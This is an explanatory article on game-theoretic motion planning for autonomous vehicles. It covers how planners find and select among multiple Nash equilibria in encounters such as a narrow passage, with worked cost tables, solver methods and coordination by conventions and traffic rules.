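# Planning when other agents may follow one of several equilibria: autonomous vehicles and other drivers

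## Why a driver's best move depends on which equilibrium the others expect

Game-theoretic motion planning is a robotics method for steering a vehicle among other road users who have their own aims and react to what the vehicle does. The planning software assigns a cost function to everyone involved and looks for an equilibrium, a combination of behaviours in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. Many encounters have more than one equilibrium. The vehicle must then start moving before it can tell which one the other drivers are following, and a move that is right under one equilibrium can be dangerous under another.

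### The narrow passage

Two cars reach opposite ends of a stretch of street with room for only one. Drivers A and B each decide, at the same moment, whether to go or yield. The table gives illustrative delays in seconds. For a near-crash and the reversing that follows, it lists the delay a driver would accept to avoid them.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | A 100, B 100 | A 0, B 4 |
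| **A yields** | A 4, B 0 | A 10, B 10 |

In the cell where A goes and B yields, B's cost would rise from 4 to 100 if it went too, and A's would rise from 0 to 10 if it yielded too. The cell is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The cell where B goes and A yields is an equilibrium for the same reason. The other two cells are not equilibria. If both drivers yield, either can cut its cost from 10 to 0 by going, and if both go, either can cut its cost from 100 to 4 by yielding.

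Game theorists call this structure an anti-coordination game, in which the good outcomes require the players to do different things. The best-known example is "chicken". *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with two robots that start midway between two charging bays, each with room for one robot. The task succeeds only if the robots pick different bays, and each must choose without seeing the other's choice.

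The passage has a third equilibrium, in which both drivers randomise. Suppose B goes with probability p. A's expected cost is then 100p if it goes and 4p + 10(1 − p) if it yields. A is indifferent when these are equal, which gives 106p = 10, so p = 10/106, or about 0.094. By symmetry, A must go with the same probability. Each driver's expected cost is about 9.4, which is worse than the cost of 4 for a driver who goes second when the order is settled. Both drivers yield and come to a standstill in about 82% of encounters, one passes cleanly in about 17%, and both go in just under 1%.

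By the same calculation, A should go if it thinks the chance that B will go is below 9.4%, and yield if it thinks the chance is higher. A's best move therefore depends on its belief about B, even when its costs stay the same. B is in the same position with respect to A, so neither can work out from the cost table alone what the other will do.

A may expect to go first, perhaps because it has the shorter distance to cover, while B expects to go first because traffic from its side has been flowing. Each then makes the best reply to what it expects, and both lose 100. If each expects the other to go first, both lose 10. Both cases are miscoordination, which occurs when agents follow strategies from different equilibria, and it can happen even when both drivers are rational. Qi and colleagues formalize this by counting an action as rational if some action by the other agent would make the joint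 outcome acceptable. Going and yielding are both rational for each driver, but only two of the four combinations are acceptable. The researchers see the same problem in recent reports of robotaxis from one company blocking one another at narrow junctions.

Planning for the worst case does not solve this problem, because it can leave both drivers waiting. A driver who goes could lose 100 in a crash, while one who yields could lose at most 10, so a driver who minimises the worst-case loss yields. If both do this, neither moves, although either could have avoided the standoff by going. Randomising to minimise the worst-case expected loss barely helps. Each driver then goes with probability 6/106, about 5.7%, and both still wait in 89% of encounters.

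### From two choices to continuous motion

Real drivers have more than two options. They can slow down without stopping, or creep forward and watch for a response. A general-sum dynamic game can include these options, which don't fit in a table with two rows. In such a game, several agents act over time, each minimising its own cost, and the costs are neither identical nor exactly opposed. The passage is an example, since both drivers want to avoid the cost of 100 but disagree about who should get the cost of 0. Because both sides can gain at merges and crossings, Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, reject treating these situations as zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, as some early work on driving did.

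*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a game, built for four intersections in Washington, D.C. The state of each vehicle is its position, heading and speed. Its controls are the curvature of its path and its acceleration, and equations of motion use the state and controls to compute the state a tenth of a second later. Each vehicle's cost adds up over a horizon of several seconds. It rises when the vehicle departs from its preferred speed or its lane, steers or brakes hard, follows too closely, or heads for a close approach with crossing traffic. A final term measures how far the vehicle is from its destination at the end of the horizon. The terms for gaps and close approaches depend on where the other cars are, so A cannot minimise its own cost without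 some expectation of B's plan.

Write a for A's whole plan and b for B's, with J_A(a, b) and J_B(a, b) for the resulting costs. The pair is a Nash equilibrium if

J_A(a, b) ≤ J_A(a′, b) for every alternative plan a′, and
J_B(a, b) ≤ J_B(a, b′) for every alternative plan b′.

The pair (a, b) is a local Nash equilibrium if the inequalities hold for all a′ close to a and all b′ close to b, so that no agent can gain by slightly changing only its own action. Planners usually look for local equilibria because finding a global one is generally computationally intractable. *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2014) gives a test similar to the one for an ordinary minimum. If the slope of each agent's cost with respect to its own action is zero, and the cost curves upwards in every direction of that action, the pair is a strict local Nash equilibrium. An agent might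 still gain from a large change in its action, even if the pair passes this test.

A car that passes first can arrive a little earlier or later without causing a problem, but to become second by gradual steps, it would have to go through plans in which both cars arrive together, which are heavily penalized. Each order of passing therefore has its own group of good plans, separated from the other group by near-collisions. These groups correspond to interaction modes, the qualitatively different ways an encounter can go, such as who passes first or on which side. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) simulated two agents on crossing paths and solved the game from many random starting guesses. The solutions fell into two groups, one for each order, and the agent that went first did slightly better by its own objective.

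Khakpour and colleagues tested whether people drive as if they were in such a game by fitting their model to the recorded paths of 819 vehicles and comparing it with two variants that differ only in how the drivers are coupled. In one, each driver reacts to fixed forecasts of the others. In the other, all drivers jointly minimise the total cost. On vehicles left out of the fitting, with only the route given, the game's average position error was 7.45 m, against 7.78 m for fixed forecasts and 7.77 m for joint minimisation. The gap is modest, but it is larger for vehicles with an interaction partner nearby, where the game did better by 0.47 m and 0.42 m, than for the rest, where it did better by 0.07 m and 0.15 m. This supports the view that drivers anticipate one another while looking after their own interests. It is weaker evidence about contested encounters, because the recorded vehicles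 rarely came close on crossing paths. Khakpour and colleagues also present the equilibrium as a way of computing how conflicts resolve, and do not claim that drivers solve games in their heads.

The same work shows a weakness of putting collision avoidance in the cost function. In 93 simulated encounters with much tighter timing than the recordings, the cars ended up overlapping in 43%. A heavier penalty on predicted conflicts reduced that to 12%. The remaining collisions happened because the penalty for contact was finite, and when the cars were close to contact, braking added more to the total cost than colliding did. A much stiffer penalty eliminated all the remaining collisions.

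Many planners forbid collisions outright instead. This rule applies to the cars jointly, so A's permitted plans depend on what B does. Once B is in the passage, A may not enter it. If the shared rule is written h(a, b) ≤ 0, a generalized Nash equilibrium is a pair of plans that satisfies it and in which each plan has the lowest cost among those the rule permits given the other plan. A generalized equilibrium can also be local. *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* (2026), for instance, requires only that no agent can lower its cost by a small, permitted change to its plan.

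Naidja and colleagues tested a planner of the generalized kind in a Renault Zoé on a test track. The Renault and a human-driven car approached a junction from opposite directions, and both turned left. In one run the Renault slowed to about 2 m/s and crossed after the human driver had cleared the junction. In another the Renault crossed first, but the human driver was still far away when it began its turn, so there was little conflict over who would go first.

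An equilibrium also depends on what counts as a plan. An open-loop plan is a list of controls fixed at the start, such as braking for two seconds and then accelerating. A feedback strategy is a rule for choosing an action at each step based on the current situation, such as braking if the other car has reached the passage and otherwise carrying on. The two produce the same path for a single vehicle with no disturbances, but they generally produce different paths when there are several agents, even if nothing unforeseen happens. If B follows a feedback strategy, A has to consider how B would respond if A edged forward, which changes A's best plan.

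*Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (Rowold, Langmann and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which a faster racing car caught up with a slower one, with 260 runs for each combination of planners. There were no collisions when both cars computed the same type of equilibrium. When the leader planned with fixed controls and the follower with feedback, 10.55% of the races ended in a collision, compared with 1.94% when the types were swapped. The cars had the same cost functions in all of these runs, so the collisions came from a mismatch in what each planner assumed about the other car. Making the follower weigh collisions ten times as heavily cut the two rates to 0.39% and zero. Racing rewards blocking, so these rates should not be applied to city streets, but the mechanism is the same as in the passage.

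A vehicle that computes fixed controls can regain much of the responsiveness of feedback through receding-horizon planning, in which it plans some seconds ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again from the new state. Khakpour and colleagues used five-second plans, recomputed every half second, for their tight encounters. Replanning corrects for a car that brakes harder than predicted, but it does not determine which equilibrium the vehicle plans for. Planners often start each computation from the previous solution, as Rowold and colleagues do to stop the car from switching back and forth between, say, overtaking on the left and on the right. The first guess can then fix the equilibrium for the whole encounter, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

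### Doubt about the equilibrium and doubt about the goal

Suppose an automated car meets a delivery van at the passage. The automated car is the ego vehicle, the one whose policy the planner has to choose. The van's driver wants to get through, and the planner has a good estimate of the van's costs, but the van may go first or second. Equilibrium uncertainty is this uncertainty about which equilibrium the others are following when their goals are known. Peters and colleagues (2020) study it with a simulated robot that is given everyone's destination and has to infer which way round the others mean to pass.

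If the van is replaced by a pedestrian in the middle of the road who has just turned to look back, she may be heading for the left kerb or the right one. Until the ego vehicle can tell where she is going, it does not know which game it is playing, which is called intent uncertainty. The example comes from *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023), which defines intent as the other agent's objective. The paper represents this uncertainty with an unknown parameter of the game and a belief, a probability distribution over the parameter's possible values that the planner updates from observations. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) uses the same formulation, and *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) links it to Bayesian games in economics, where each player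 has a private "type". Economists make much the same distinction when they separate strategic uncertainty, about what others will do, from structural uncertainty, about the game itself.

Many planning methods nevertheless treat both as one hidden variable, for a good practical reason. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that an automated vehicle has no direct access to other road users' intentions, goals or planned manoeuvres. It has to infer them from movement, context and traffic rules. In either case, the planner has a short list of hypotheses, each of which predicts a path. It compares the predictions with what the other road user does next and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it better, using the same arithmetic for "van goes first" as for "pedestrian goes left".

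The difference matters once the ego vehicle acts. In the pedestrian model, the pedestrian has one true intent throughout the encounter. Braking may give her time to reveal it, but it does not change her destination. In the 2020 model, the hidden equilibrium can change from one step to the next as people respond to the robot. If the ego vehicle stops at the passage, going first becomes the van's best reply. A planner that treats the van's place in the order as a fixed intent ignores the effect of its own movement on that order, and it may wait for a signal from a van driver who is also waiting for one. The opposite error is to treat the pedestrian's destination as negotiable and accelerate to try to make her choose the other kerb.

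Knowing a pedestrian's destination doesn't settle which equilibrium she expects. Even if she is clearly going left, she may walk on or stop to let the car pass. Two destinations with two possible crossing orders each make four hypotheses, and a planner that computes one equilibrium per destination considers only two. Simulations can hide this omission. Peters and colleagues (2023) required the car to pass behind the pedestrian, which removes one of the options, and they generated her behaviour from a solution of the game for her true destination. Their results are therefore much less informative about uncertainty over equilibria than about uncertainty over goals. The 2020 experiments have the opposite limitation, because the robot was told every destination and the simulated people had already agreed on an equilibrium among themselves.

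It can be useful not to separate a driver's preferences from the equilibrium the driver expects. Peters and colleagues (2020) point out that people may have cultural or other preferences for passing on a particular side that the cost function leaves out. A planner that infers the equilibrium picks up such a preference without knowing its source. This works well when the planner only needs a forecast, but less well when the forecast depends on what the ego vehicle does next. For example, a van that slows before the passage may be yielding, or its driver may be about to turn into a driveway on the near side. Both explanations fit the slowing equally well. But if the ego vehicle hesitates, a driver who was yielding may decide to go, while one heading for the driveway will turn into it regardless.

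## Finding the equilibria of a driving encounter

A planner needs a list of the possible equilibria before it can form a belief about which one the other agents are following. Most solvers return only one equilibrium, and which one depends on where the computation starts, because collision avoidance splits the workable plans into separate groups.

### Why the workable plans fall into groups

Suppose the two drivers at the narrow passage each want to enter it 4 seconds from now. Neither can reach it in under 2 seconds, and their entries must be at least 3 seconds apart. Each driver's cost is the squared difference between their actual and preferred entry times.

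If A enters at 4 seconds and B at 7, the pair (4, 7) satisfies the three-second rule, as does (7, 4), where B goes first. Their midpoint is (5.5, 5.5), where the cars meet head-on. The set of plans that satisfy the rule is therefore not convex, because a convex set contains every blend of any two of its plans. It has two pieces, one for each order, separated by a band of collisions. A solver that improves a plan in small steps without breaking the rule cannot cross this band, so its final plan keeps the order it started with.

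The same thing happens with whole trajectories. If we plot A's progress along its route on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, an encounter is a curve from the bottom left to the top right, and the positions with both cars in the passage form a block in the middle. The curve runs below the block if A goes first and above it if B does, and no gradual change can move it from one side to the other without cutting through the block. In topology, two paths with the same endpoints belong to the same homotopy class if one can change continuously into the other without touching an obstacle. The two orders are therefore different homotopy classes.

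Passing on the left and passing on the right are also different classes of path, here defined on the ground plan of the road. *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* gives each path a signature that records, for every other agent, whether the path winds around it clockwise, anticlockwise or not at all.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n agents, so if each pair has two ways to pass, there are 2^(n(n − 1)/2) combinations. When all the agents must use the same gap in turn, some of these are impossible, because A cannot go before B, B before C, and C before A. That leaves one mode for each order in which the agents can go.

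| Agents | Pairs | Combinations of pairwise choices | Orders through one gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 |

These figures are only a guide to the number of equilibria, because a class may contain many equilibria, or none if, for example, it requires a pointless detour. Fixed obstacles add more classes. Bhatt, Askari and colleagues (2024), in *MultiNash-PF*, found six equilibria for two agents that swap places around a large obstacle. In two, the agents take opposite sides of the obstacle. In the other four, which differ in the side taken and in which agent goes first, both agents take the same side and one gives way.

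### How a local solver works

*Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) introduced a widely used method for games of this kind. It extends a standard technique from controlling one robot to games with several agents. A game with linear equations of motion and quadratic costs is easy to solve. A driving game has neither, so the algorithm solves a series of games of that simpler form that approximate it.

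1. Guess a strategy for every agent and simulate the motion from the current state. This gives one joint trajectory.
2. Near that trajectory, replace the equations of motion with linear ones and each agent's cost with a quadratic one.
3. Solve this simpler game, working backwards from the last time step. The solution is a rule for each agent, u = û − P·δx − α. Here û is the control on the old trajectory, δx is the distance of the current state from that trajectory, P sets the reaction to that distance, and α is a fixed correction.
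4. Apply only a fraction of the correction α, for example one hundredth.
5. Simulate again with the new strategies, and repeat until the trajectory stops changing. At that point α is zero.

The fourth step is necessary because the approximation holds only near the old trajectory. The full correction often moves the new trajectory so far away that the computation diverges. With a single agent, the algorithm can choose a step size that lowers the cost. In a game, one agent's cost may have to rise while another's falls, so the algorithm can't choose the step size this way, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues give no guarantee that the procedure will converge. It usually did converge in practice. It solved an example with two cars and a pedestrian at an intersection in under 0.25 seconds on a 2017 laptop. On a small robot moving among two people, each new solution took less than 50 milliseconds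 when the computation started from the previous solution.

These steps never compare one order of passing with another. The first simulated trajectory already has someone going first, and the later approximations cover only trajectories near it. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured how the starting strategies affect the result, using three simulated people who wanted to change places in a corridor too narrow for all of them to pass at once. They ran the solver from 500 random initial strategies, keeping the positions, goals and costs the same, and redrew the six that failed to converge. All but five of the final results fell into three groups, and in each group one or more people accepted a slightly higher cost to make room. In the other five, people came within half a metre of each other, although the costs were meant to keep them at least a metre apart.

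Khakpour and colleagues use this type of solver in their model of drivers in Washington, D.C., and note that the starting guess and the parameters determine which equilibrium it reaches. They argue that one local equilibrium is enough for a traffic simulator, which only has to resolve each conflict in some plausible way. An ego vehicle needs more than one, because the other driver may expect a different resolution.

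Other local solvers find a single equilibrium in different ways. Iterated best response optimises one agent's plan while holding the rest fixed, then moves to the next agent, and stops when no plan changes. Augmented-Lagrangian solvers, such as ALGAMES, search for a point that satisfies all the agents' first-order conditions together, and add penalties for broken constraints. Sequential quadratic programming, used by the solver DGSQP, works towards the same conditions by solving a series of quadratic subproblems. Mixed-complementarity solvers treat these conditions as a system of equations and inequalities. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) points out that such methods find open-loop plans, and that feedback strategies can take a lot of computation.

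Even one equilibrium can be hard to compute when the cars are close together. *A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps* (Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari, 2026) compared three solvers on 1,200 simulated racing situations in which two cars started side by side or nearly so. DGSQP succeeded in 62.0% of them, with a median time of 0.70 seconds, but the slowest 5% of its successes took more than 7.3 seconds. Iterated best response succeeded in 88.4%, with a median of 0.24 seconds, but 8.4% of its solutions broke the safety distance, compared with 0.8% for DGSQP. The paper's own method, which replaces the second car's optimisation with a neural network trained beforehand, succeeded in 70.0%, and 7.1% of its solutions broke the safety distance.

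### Solutions that are not equilibria

A solver can also converge to a point that is not an equilibrium. First-order conditions require only that each agent's cost has zero slope, which is true at a maximum as well as at a minimum.

The three-second rule at the passage can be replaced with a smooth penalty that is highest when both cars enter at the same moment. If both drivers plan to enter at 4 seconds, each driver's own cost is flat because that is the preferred time, and the penalty is flat because it is at its peak. The first-order conditions therefore hold even though the cars would meet head-on. If the penalty falls steeply enough on both sides of the peak, either driver would do better by entering slightly earlier or later. A solver that starts from a perfectly symmetric guess can still stop at this point. The curvature test in *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in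 Continuous Games* would rule it out as a local equilibrium, but a solver has to run that test as an extra step.

Iterative linear-quadratic games have a related weakness. The final strategies are an exact equilibrium of the last approximate game, but the approximation omits some of the ways one agent's controls affect another's cost. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues therefore warn that these strategies may not be a local Nash equilibrium of the original game, and Khakpour and colleagues call their solver's output a "candidate".

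Naidja and colleagues, whose planner drove the Renault Zoé, directly measure the incentive to deviate. For each pair of plans, their solver estimates how much each driver could gain by switching to another plan, then adds the two gains. The sum is zero at an equilibrium. A swarm of candidate pairs moves through the space of plans towards lower sums. The search took 20 to 49 milliseconds on average with 50 to 160 plans per driver. However, the solver compares each plan only with a random sample of alternatives, so the estimated gain can be zero even when a better plan exists outside the sample. It also returns only the best pair in the swarm rather than a list of equilibria.

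### Potential games

Searching for several equilibria is much easier when a single function can stand in for all the agents' costs. A game is a potential game if there is a function F such that, whenever one agent changes its own plan, F changes by exactly as much as that agent's cost:

J_A(a′, b) − J_A(a, b) = F(a′, b) − F(a, b), and
J_B(a, b′) − J_B(a, b) = F(a, b′) − F(a, b).

The table of delays for the narrow passage has this property. Let F be 96 if both drivers go, 10 if both yield, and 0 if exactly one goes. When B goes and A switches from going to yielding, A's delay falls from 100 to 4, a drop of 96, and F also drops by 96. Every other switch by a single driver also changes that driver's delay and F by the same amount. The two cells where F is 0 are the two equilibria in which one driver goes first and the other yields. At a minimum of F, no agent can lower its own cost by changing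 only its own plan, because that would also lower F. When plans are continuous, every local minimum of F is a local Nash equilibrium for the same reason. The solver can then treat the game as an ordinary optimisation problem with several local minima.

Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, worked out which driving costs qualify. An agent's cost may contain any terms that depend only on its own plan, such as speed, comfort and lane keeping, plus a term for each other agent that is the same for both members of the pair. F is then the sum of everyone's own terms plus each pair's shared term, counted once. The symmetry condition is reasonable for a collision between two similar cars, but it fails if a cyclist wants two metres of clearance from a lorry whose driver is content with one. Rabbani and colleagues consider potential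 games too restrictive for competitive interactions in general.

Liu and colleagues find one equilibrium by minimising F, and they prefer the global minimum because F takes everyone's costs into account. They note that iterated best response may reach a different equilibrium of the same game. At the passage, the global minimum does not determine who goes first, because F is 0 for both orders.

Searching only for minima of F can miss equilibria. With the three-second rule as a hard constraint, F is the sum of the two drivers' costs, (t_A − 4)² + (t_B − 4)². Its minima are (2.5, 5.5) and (5.5, 2.5), where the first car enters 1.5 seconds earlier than its driver would like and the second enters 1.5 seconds later. But (4, 7) is also a generalized Nash equilibrium, because A enters exactly when it wants to and B cannot enter any earlier without breaking the rule. Every pair in which A enters between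 2 and 4 seconds and B follows 3 seconds later is an equilibrium. F has no minimum at (4, 7) because its value falls if both cars enter earlier together, but A has no reason to enter earlier and B cannot do so alone.

The method still finds both orders in this example, but it gets the timing wrong if the first driver does not intend to hurry for the other's benefit. A planner that expects B at 5.5 seconds may misread B if it is on course for 7. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the potential may not produce every equilibrium, but say it has been enough for their navigation problems.

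### Searching for several equilibria

The simplest way to find several equilibria is to run a local solver from many random guesses and discard the duplicates. This wastes much of the computation because many guesses lead to the same equilibrium. MultiNash-PF, Bhatt and colleagues' algorithm, first roughly locates the local minima of F and then runs an accurate solver once for each.

To make the map, the algorithm turns the optimisation into an estimation problem. Each agent has a reference path, which it would follow if it were alone. The algorithm treats these paths and the absence of collisions as noisy measurements of what the agents will do. Joint trajectories that stay near the reference paths, use little control effort and avoid collisions then have a high probability, so each valley of F becomes a peak of probability. A particle filter, which represents a probability distribution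 by a set of samples, explores these peaks. Each of its 50 particles is a whole trajectory for both agents, which the filter builds one time step at a time and steers towards regions of high probability.

The algorithm then groups the particles by Fréchet distance. If a person walked along one path and a dog along the other, both free to vary their speed but not to turn back, the Fréchet distance would be the length of the shortest leash that let them both reach the end. The average trajectory of each group becomes the starting guess for IPOPT, a general-purpose optimisation program, which refines it into a local equilibrium.

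Bhatt and colleagues compared MultiNash-PF with random starts in the problem of two agents and an obstacle, repeating each method 100 times. Random starts needed 18.6 runs of IPOPT on average to find all six equilibria, while MultiNash-PF always needed six. MultiNash-PF took 3.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.7 for random starts. The particle filter accounted for only 0.37 of those 3.4 seconds, and refining the six answers took most of the rest. The researchers knew there were six equilibria, so they knew when to stop the random starts. On a road, nobody knows the number in advance, so random starts have no natural stopping point, and the particle filter gives no sign when it has missed a group.

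A car at 50 km/h covers about 47 metres in 3.4 seconds, which is too far to drive without an updated plan. In their trial with a person, Bhatt and colleagues had the robot compute its two equilibria in advance.

*Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* (2026) achieves much shorter times by listing the path classes. For each agent, the planner places points to the left and right of every other agent, connects them into paths, and keeps the shortest path for each signature. It then ranks every combination of the agents' paths by length, smoothness and crowding. It uses the best few as starting guesses for a potential game and adds constraints that keep each agent on its assigned side of the others.

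One example with five agents had 270 combinations, so the ranking matters. In 100 simulations for each number of agents, the combination with the lowest final cost was always among the first 3 in the ranking for three agents, the first 8 for four and the first 22 for five. A complete planning step took about 44 milliseconds for three agents, 232 for five and 1.3 seconds for six. In three-agent simulations, the robots kept further apart and finished sooner than with a potential game that started from straight lines, taking 16.1 seconds on average instead of 17.7. When a person walked unpredictably between two real robots, the solver for the straight-line version crashed, while the other version found a different way around.

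These speeds are practical for small groups, but the list covers only some of the modes that matter in traffic. While generating paths, the planner treats the other agents as discs fixed at their current positions. Its signatures therefore distinguish passing on the left from passing on the right, but not going first from going second. At the narrow passage, the car can follow the same path, with the same signature, whether it waits for the other car or goes ahead of it. The planner also carries out only the solution with the lowest objective value, which includes a penalty for changing class between steps. To hedge between equilibria, it would have to keep the other solutions as well.

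### Searching a graph of possible motions

Local methods check only whether small changes to a plan would improve it. Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, aim to check large changes too. In their overtaking example, a local solver starts with the faster car behind and settles on an equilibrium where it stays there. Their method, Game-Theoretic Nested Search, also considers plans in which the faster car overtakes, and finds an equilibrium among them.

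The method first builds a graph for each robot. Each node is a combination of position, heading, speed and steering angle, and each edge is a one-second motion the robot can physically perform. An outer search then extends joint plans for all the robots, one second at a time, starting with the plans that appear best by a global objective chosen by the user. Before the outer search accepts a plan, an inner search takes each robot in turn, keeps the other robots' paths fixed, and looks for a path that is better for that robot. If it finds one for any robot, the outer search drops the plan and all its extensions.

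Dropping a plan this early is safe because the method requires a deviation to end in the same state, after the same number of steps, as the path it replaces. If a robot can improve the first three seconds of a ten-second plan under this rule, it can attach the original last seven seconds to the improved start and have a better ten-second plan. A plan that begins with a section that fails the test therefore can't be an equilibrium. Engle and colleagues prove that the search returns the equilibrium with the lowest global cost.

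The proof applies to open-loop plans on the graph. The restriction on deviations also makes the result weaker than an ordinary Nash equilibrium, because a robot might gain by finishing further down the road than planned, and the inner search would not detect this.

The global objective determines which equilibrium the search finds. At a four-way intersection, Engle and colleagues used αJ₁ + (1 − α)J₂, where J₁ and J₂ are the two robots' costs. Robot 1 crossed first when α was at least 0.5, and otherwise Robot 2 did. In a motorway merge, shifting weight away from the merging robot and adding a penalty for closeness made it wait for a gap instead of merging aggressively. A planner could build a list of equilibria by repeating the search with different weights, but it would find only those that minimise the global objective for some choice of weights.

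Solving times vary too much for this method to run in a moving car. The easiest crossroads problems took about 5 milliseconds. On a racetrack, with the goal at the same distance, solving took 0.25 seconds for two robots and 526 seconds for three. These times exclude building the graphs, which happens beforehand.

The global objective coordinates the robots only if they all use the same one. When Engle and colleagues gave each robot a trajectory from a different equilibrium, the robots collided in most cases. They then let every robot observe the others and replan at each step, using its own cost as the global objective, so that each computed the equilibrium with the lowest cost to itself. Almost all of those scenarios also ended in a collision.

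## Fixing the equilibrium in advance: selection criteria, traffic rules and training

Two drivers can know every equilibrium and still not know which one to follow. The simplest remedy is to settle the choice before they meet, so that both expect the same driver to go first. Qi and colleagues distinguish explicit ways of doing this, such as assigning roles and priorities, from implicit ones, in which agents train together and apply what they learned in every encounter.

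### Selection by costs

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out two criteria for choosing between equilibria that depend only on the agents' costs. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every agent has a lower cost in it. Suppose two cars can pass each other around a large obstacle if both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise. If clockwise is quicker for both, it payoff-dominates anticlockwise.

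Risk dominance depends on what each agent loses by leaving an equilibrium alone. Take a game in which each agent has two choices, with equilibria (a, b) and (a′, b′). The pair (a, b) risk-dominates (a′, b′) if

[J_A(a′, b) − J_A(a, b)] × [J_B(a, b′) − J_B(a, b)] > [J_A(a, b′) − J_A(a′, b′)] × [J_B(a′, b) − J_B(a′, b′)].

Each bracket is a deviation loss, the amount one agent loses if it switches while the other stays. The criterion favours the equilibrium that agents lose more by leaving.

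At the narrow passage, neither order payoff-dominates the other, because each driver prefers to go first. Risk dominance also ties. In either order, the driver who goes first would lose 10 by yielding and the driver who yields would lose 96 by going, so the product of the two losses is 960 for both orders. No criterion based only on the costs can break this tie, since swapping the drivers' names turns one order into the other. The only equilibrium in which both drivers use the same strategy is the mixed one, in which they randomise between going and yielding.

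Now suppose A is towing a trailer and would have to reverse out of B's way. If A yields and B goes, A's cost is now 20 instead of 4. The other costs stay the same.

| Equilibrium | A's deviation loss | B's deviation loss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goes, B yields | 10 − 0 = 10 | 100 − 4 = 96 | 960 |
| B goes, A yields | 100 − 20 = 80 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 800 |

Risk dominance selects the equilibrium in which A goes first, because A has reason to accept a greater risk that the other driver will also go. A now does better by going whenever the chance that B will go is below 11.1%, while B's threshold is still 9.4%. Payoff dominance still does not select either equilibrium, because B still prefers to go first.

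The criterion works only if both drivers know each other's payoffs, and B may not have seen the trailer. It also gives a definite answer however close the two products are. If A lost 4.1 seconds by yielding instead of 4, the products would be 960 and 959 and A would go first, although no driver could notice a tenth of a second. Two planners with slightly different estimates could each calculate that its own car has priority.

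### Focal points, conventions and signals

People often coordinate using details that a cost table leaves out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone if they had not agreed on a place. Many chose Grand Central Station. An answer that stands out to both sides in this way is called a focal point. At the passage, the focal point might be that the nearer car goes first, or the one coming uphill. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that focal points depend on context the participants already share. A robot that measures distance and slope precisely may still have no information about which of them the other driver has noticed.

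Repeated encounters can turn a solution into a convention. The philosopher David Lewis (1969) described a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with several possible solutions, according to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026). For example, where everyone drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left alone, but the left would work just as well if everyone switched together, as Sweden's drivers did when the country changed sides overnight in 1967.

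Drivers who have neither a focal point nor a convention can use a signal. The mathematician Robert Aumann described this solution in 1974 and called it a correlated equilibrium. A random device recommends an action to each agent, and no agent can lower its expected cost by disobeying if the others obey. If r_A and r_B are the recommendations, the condition for A is

E[J_A(r_A, r_B) | r_A] ≤ E[J_A(a′, r_B) | r_A] for every alternative a′,

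and the condition for B has the same form. The expectation is there because A may see only its own recommendation.

A traffic light at the passage could give A green and B red half the time, and the reverse otherwise. Each setting matches one of the two orders, so neither driver gains by disobeying. Each driver's expected cost is ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, compared with about 9.4 in the mixed equilibrium. Each driver's action is random in both cases, but the light coordinates the two actions, which rules out the two bad cells of the table.

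### Right-of-way rules and messages

A right-of-way rule coordinates drivers as the light does, but without any equipment. The signal is a feature of the encounter that both drivers can see, such as who arrived first or who is coming from the right. A driver who has priority in half of all encounters has the same expected cost of 2 as under the light.

A traffic rule settles who goes first only if it picks out one driver and the drivers agree on which one. "Priority to the right" doesn't settle the order when four cars reach a crossroads together, because each has another on its right. It also doesn't settle which of two cars facing each other across a narrow passage goes first, since neither is on the other's right. Under a first-come rule, two drivers who arrive almost together may each believe they were first.

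A priority rule works at the passage only if drivers rarely misread it. Suppose each driver independently misreads the priority with probability ε and acts on that reading. When A believes it has priority, the chance that B will also go is 2ε(1 − ε). Given the costs at the passage, A should go only if this chance is below 9.4%, which requires ε to be below about 5%. If misreadings are more frequent, a driver who believes they have priority does better by waiting, and the rule no longer produces an equilibrium.

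Deliberate rule-breaking has the same effect. If more than 9.4% of the drivers who should yield go anyway, the driver with priority should wait for them. Local custom can also replace the written rule. In Pittsburgh, drivers turning left often go as soon as the light turns green, and oncoming drivers let them, even though the law gives oncoming traffic priority. An automated car that follows the law there follows a different equilibrium from the drivers around it.

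Software can also assign the order directly, as leader-follower planners do by making one car the leader. Qi and colleagues object that this does not suit a partner designed through a different process, and that two cars running the same program may both claim priority.

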